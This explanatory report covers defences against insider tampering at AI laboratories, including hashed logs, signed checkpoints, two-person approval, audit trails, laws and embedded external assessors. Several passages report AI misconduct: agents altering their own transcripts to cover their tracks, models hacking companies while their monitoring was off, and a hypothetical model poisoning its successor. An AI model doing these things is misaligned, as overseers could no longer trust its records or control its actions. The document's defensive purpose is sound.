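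Fingerprints can leak a company's secrets when the entries they cover are short. A hash of a large dataset reveals practically nothing about its contents, but if an entry contains only a learning rate, an outsider can hash a few thousand plausible rates and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this, if the laboratory keeps the number secret until somebody needs to check the entry.

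A log doesn't show whether an entry was true when somebody made it. If a model got 131 answers right and somebody enters 142, the log will preserve 142, along with the time of the entry and the account used. Those details make it harder to change the story later, but the number is still wrong. Entries should therefore come directly from the machine that did the work, and somebody should occasionally check them by regrading answers or repeating training steps.

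The program that records an AI agent's actions also has to run somewhere the agent cannot access. Some of OpenAI's agents altered the output in their own transcripts, and a hash chain applied afterwards would have protected the altered version. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Sam Manning, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, as saying those agents were trying to "cover their tracks".

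Recording also has to be switched on. Manning's colleague Alan Chan told reporters that models inside laboratories often run without the safeguards that protect the public versions. Gioino reports that Anthropic said its Claude models were running without their usual safety monitoring when they hacked three companies during tests. A laboratory may have good reasons to stop blocking an agent's actions during a test, because it wants to see what the agent can do, but those aren't reasons to stop recording those actions.

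### Signed checkpoints and build provenance

A hash identifies a file, and a digital signature shows who vouched for it. The signer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, wherever the file has been since. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a tool that lists every file in a model with its hash and signs the whole list, so nobody can replace even one file unnoticed.

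An engineer authorized to sign checkpoints can sign a poisoned one, and an insider who steals the signing key can sign anything. Laboratories can make theft less likely by keeping the key in a device that makes signatures but never releases the key. The device should also log each signature, since someone with access to it could still use the key.

Build provenance goes further by recording how a file came to exist. SLSA, a security framework for ordinary software, defines three levels of it:

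1. The build system produces a statement of what it built, from which source code and by what process.
2. A hosted build service, not the developer's own computer, produces and signs the statement.
3. The service also keeps the signing key away from the developer's build steps and stops one build from interfering with another.

The third level matters most against insiders because a developer can choose what to build but cannot make the service sign a false statement about it. At the first level, a dishonest developer can write the false statement themselves.

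A training run resembles a software build whose inputs include a dataset and an earlier checkpoint. Atlas, a research framework from Intel, extends signed provenance to each stage of a model's lifecycle and combines it with hardware attestation like that used in attested evaluations. A laboratory could protect the log in the same way, by using a secure enclave to run the program that writes the entries.

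A provenance statement records a model's data, code and approver, so investigators have a short list of things to check if the model misbehaves a year later. It doesn't show that the code or data were sound.

### Two-person approval

A review policy that engineers can skip provides little protection against a deliberate insider. xAI had a review process for Grok's instructions, and somebody got around it. The software has to enforce two-person approval, so that a change takes no effect until a second authorised person approves that exact version, and the approval lapses if the author edits it afterwards. SLSA's highest level for source code includes a two-person rule of this kind.

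The rule forces an insider to deceive or recruit a colleague. Deceiving a colleague may not be hard, since Shenoy and colleagues' auditors missed most of the planted flaws even though they were looking for sabotage. A reviewer who spends five minutes on a change and expects no sabotage will probably miss more. The rule works much better against crude acts, such as replacing a checkpoint, deleting a log or adding an unexplained file to a dataset, because a second person would ask why.

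Researchers will object that waiting for approval slows them down, and sometimes the delay would be unreasonable. If a run on 10,000 processors crashes at night and each processor costs $2 an hour, waiting three hours for a colleague to wake up costs $60,000. The software can let one person make an emergency change, but alert others at once and require a review the next day. Small experiments probably don't need a second approver. Requiring one matters most for things that many projects share, such as libraries, approved datasets and graders, and for the few training runs too expensive to repeat.

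AI agents make it harder to count how many people were involved in a change. An engineer who has one agent write a change and another approve it is still one person, and two copies of a model may share blind spots or motives. But when a model writes most of a company's code, people can't review every line. A sensible compromise would be to have a model from a different developer review everything and to reserve human approval for shared components. The human approver should see the code changes, not only the agent's summary.

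### Audit trails in drug regulation

Drug companies have kept records like these for decades because regulators require them. Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, a 1997 rule on electronic records, calls for secure, time-stamped audit trails that a computer generates automatically. The trail must show when someone created, modified or deleted a record, and a change must not hide the earlier value. If a nurse corrects a blood pressure from 150 to 130, an inspector should be able to see both numbers, who made the change and when.

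E6(R3), the latest international guideline on running clinical trials, adds that nobody should disable the audit trail. It allows changes to the trail only in rare cases, such as removing a patient's name entered by mistake, and requires a logged justification for them.

An audit trail helps detect tampering only if someone reviews it. Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, recalled its entire product range in 2005 after serious problems with its testing emerged. Chemists had altered test results so that failing products appeared to pass. The laboratory's software kept an audit trail, but the quality staff who approved each batch had not been reviewing it. Inspectors who examined the electronic data could see the alterations, which did not show in the printed results.

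Audit trails also fail when the people they record can switch them off. The US Food and Drug Administration has repeatedly reprimanded drug laboratories for disabling audit trails or letting analysts use administrator accounts that could delete data. Its guidance now recommends giving administrator rights to people who are not responsible for the contents of the records. At many AI laboratories, this would mean the researchers who run an experiment could not also administer the storage that holds its logs.

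Even a perfect audit trail would not have stopped the fraudulent centre in the European stroke trial, which enrolled hundreds of patients who never received the drugs. A doctor who invents a patient and types the data in once makes no changes for the trail to record. The timestamps might still look odd, for instance if six months of visits were all entered within ten minutes, but an honest doctor catching up on paperwork would leave the same pattern.

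Regulators therefore don't rely on audit trails alone. E6(R3) also calls for the organisers of trials to look for signs of manipulated data, as three employees of CluePoints, which sells software for this purpose, point out in Applied Clinical Trials. Across 786 studies, the company's software raised nearly 30,000 warnings about measurements such as blood pressure. Reviewers judged that 32% of these reflected a real problem, but that figure includes carelessness as well as fraud, so it is a poor guide to how often a warning exposes a fabricator. At one site in a heart disease study, blood pressures varied far less than elsewhere, and further checks confirmed fraud. The article also reports that reviewers tend not to pursue such warnings when the values look normal.

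Staff at an AI laboratory will probably be tempted to leave its logs unread, so someone has to read them on a schedule, starting with emergency changes, deleted files and unreviewed edits. To test whether that person is paying attention, the laboratory could occasionally plant a harmless unauthorised change and measure how long it takes anyone to ask about it.

### From a damaged run to a name

Detailed access records are a form of staff surveillance, and employees have reason to dislike them. A company could use them to track who works late or to find out who spoke to a journalist. It can limit such uses by recording only actions on code, data, models and results, and leaving out private messages and keystrokes. It should also tell staff what it records. An append-only log with an outside copy still works when everyone knows about it, unlike the hidden cameras at Michigan, which worked because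 Vipul Bhrigu did not know about them.

How the company searches the records matters as much as what they contain. Suppose software screens 2,000 employees for unusual behaviour, one of them is a saboteur, and the software wrongly flags 1% of honest people. It will flag about 20 innocent employees and at most one guilty one. If investigators instead start with a damaged checkpoint and list the accounts that accessed it in the hour when it changed, they may find only three, and they have a known event to explain. Searching by a person's name should require a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the log should record each such search.

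Before anyone accuses the owner of an account, investigators should rule out an agent's action and faulty hardware, and ask the owner what happened. They should also preserve every intermediate version of the files and give the accused access to them. Gaps in these versions made the Gino case harder to settle. Good records also protect innocent people. At Michigan, a record of who opened the refrigerator might have quickly cleared Heather Ames of sabotaging her own experiments.

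### What laboratories and laws require now

Some AI companies have described their safeguards against insiders, which are mostly meant to prevent theft. In 2024 OpenAI described a system that can require several people to approve access to sensitive resources. In 2025 Anthropic announced that it required two people to authorise access to its models' parameters and limited how fast data could leave its systems. The security standard Anthropic was applying was not designed to stop the most sophisticated insiders. Limiting data transfers does not protect against sabotage, since a saboteur does not need to take anything out.

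Theft and spying have also had most of the attention since. In October 2026 OpenAI fired an engineer whom federal prosecutors accuse of bugging its headquarters, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). The accusation is unproven and does not concern tampering. In DiMolfetta and Croxton's *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (2026), researchers said the case showed that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said some staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices before late 2022.

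*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025), the state's law on advanced AI, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights (the parameters) from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". If the company breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

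The duty to report incidents is much narrower. A developer must report unauthorised modification of a model's weights within 15 days of discovering it, but only if the modification caused death or bodily injury. If an insider ruined a training run worth $100 million, the company would normally not have to report it. The rule also doesn't cover falsified evaluation results, because it applies to weights. A company that knowingly published a falsified result might break the law's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident.

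Tampering by an AI model can be reportable even if no one is injured. The law covers deception that a model uses against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their records during a test of hacking ability, which was not designed to provoke deception. It is harder to judge whether they increased catastrophic risk enough to count, and OpenAI would make that judgment first.

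California officials must publish anonymised summaries of reported incidents every year, starting in 2027. These could become the first official figures on tampering at AI companies, although the law's narrow definition of an incident will exclude most cases. The law doesn't require companies to keep logs of training or evaluation. Its only record-keeping rule requires a company that redacts a published document to keep the full version for five years.

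The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about security. The code is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, according to Georgetown University's CSET. Signatories must say which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders. They must also check the backgrounds of employees and contractors with access to model parameters, prevent copying to unmanaged devices, and inspect data centres for unauthorised people and equipment, according to the security association ASIS International.

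The commitment behind these measures covers unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. An engineer who poisons a dataset they are authorised to edit does not clearly fit any of these categories. The commitment also exempts any model less capable than one whose parameters are already public. This exemption makes sense for theft, since there is little point in stealing a model worse than a free one, but not for sabotage, because a company's customers depend on its model even if a better one is available elsewhere.

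### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, two companies began letting outside assessors work on their premises. One argument for this is that many problems arise long before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a model in internal use that poisons its successor. An outsider who tests only the final checkpoint would be too late to see this happen.

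Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR in October. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it set out in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms that three of the teams work under differ considerably:

| Team | What it can examine | Limits on what it can publish |
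|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six people | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Anthropic cannot veto findings. It can require redactions in set categories, and it decides what belongs in them |
| Apollo at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints and training data, records of interventions in training, and monitoring systems | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
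| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A few models, selected alignment evaluations and many past transcripts | OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

The terms for METR come from *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Those for Apollo come from *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) and statements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In a separate project at OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, using checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

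Redaction is already a serious constraint. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic said was to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that redactions existed and describe the important ones, so readers know roughly what was removed. But readers cannot check METR's interpretation of that evidence, and METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

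OpenAI's programme gives assessors less freedom, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any requests for more access. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full, unredacted report.

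The other restriction is on conversations with staff. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, noted that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

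These conditions would hamper an investigation of tampering. If an engineer told Apollo that a colleague had altered a checkpoint, Apollo could not publish the claim unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. That rule is reasonable because it protects the colleague from a false accusation. But it makes independent records essential, because without them OpenAI decides whether the public hears about the problem. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may still disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

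The published assignments concern the models' behaviour and the companies' safeguards, and none includes looking for tampering by staff. OpenAI's principles for assessors, described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), include the closely related question of whether a team actually followed the conditions in its safety case, the structured argument that a model's risks are under control. The principles would also give laboratories time to fix problems before assessors publish them. In a tampering case, that delay would allow repairs but put evidence at risk, so assessors should copy the relevant hashes first.

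Embedded assessors could also start holding the latest fingerprint of the laboratory's logs almost immediately. They would not need to read the logs, and a properly made fingerprint contains no secrets, so the companies' usual reason for redaction would not apply. If a dispute arose a year later, the assessors could use the fingerprint to check whether anyone had rewritten the logs since.

Deeper access is riskier for the companies because information could leak through any outsider who has it. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached. Working on company premises and equipment, as METR's team at Anthropic does, reduces this risk. But the company then administers the computers the assessors use, so the assessors should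 keep at least their hashes somewhere else.

### Protecting people who report problems

Colleagues often notice misconduct before it shows up in any record, so they need a safe way to report it. SB 53 bars developers from punishing covered employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If an employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported monthly updates. Officers and directors receive quarterly briefings on these reports, but not on any that accuse them.

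Under California's SB 53, a covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary researcher whose experiments keep failing for no apparent reason, as Ames's did, would probably not qualify, and most reports of a spoiled experiment would not involve catastrophic risk. SB 53 also does not include outside assessors or journalists among the people to whom a covered employee can safely report. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report legal violations.

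A laboratory can fill these gaps with its own policy. It could let anyone, including interns and contractors, report suspected tampering, and it could send each report to someone outside the reporter's chain of command. That person should first preserve the logs, checkpoints and answers involved, then decide whether the report is plausible. At Michigan, senior colleagues dismissed Ames's complaint, and the poisoning continued.

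The laboratory can preserve the files without accusing anyone, so it can do this even when the reporter seems mistaken or is a suspect. It should protect people whose honest reports turn out to be wrong, since most unexplained failures will be bugs, and punish only those who knowingly make false reports. Anonymity may be hard to provide. If one of three people working on a run reports a problem, the other two can guess who it was. Routine checks on randomly chosen runs would give the reporter some cover, because an investigation could then begin without a report.
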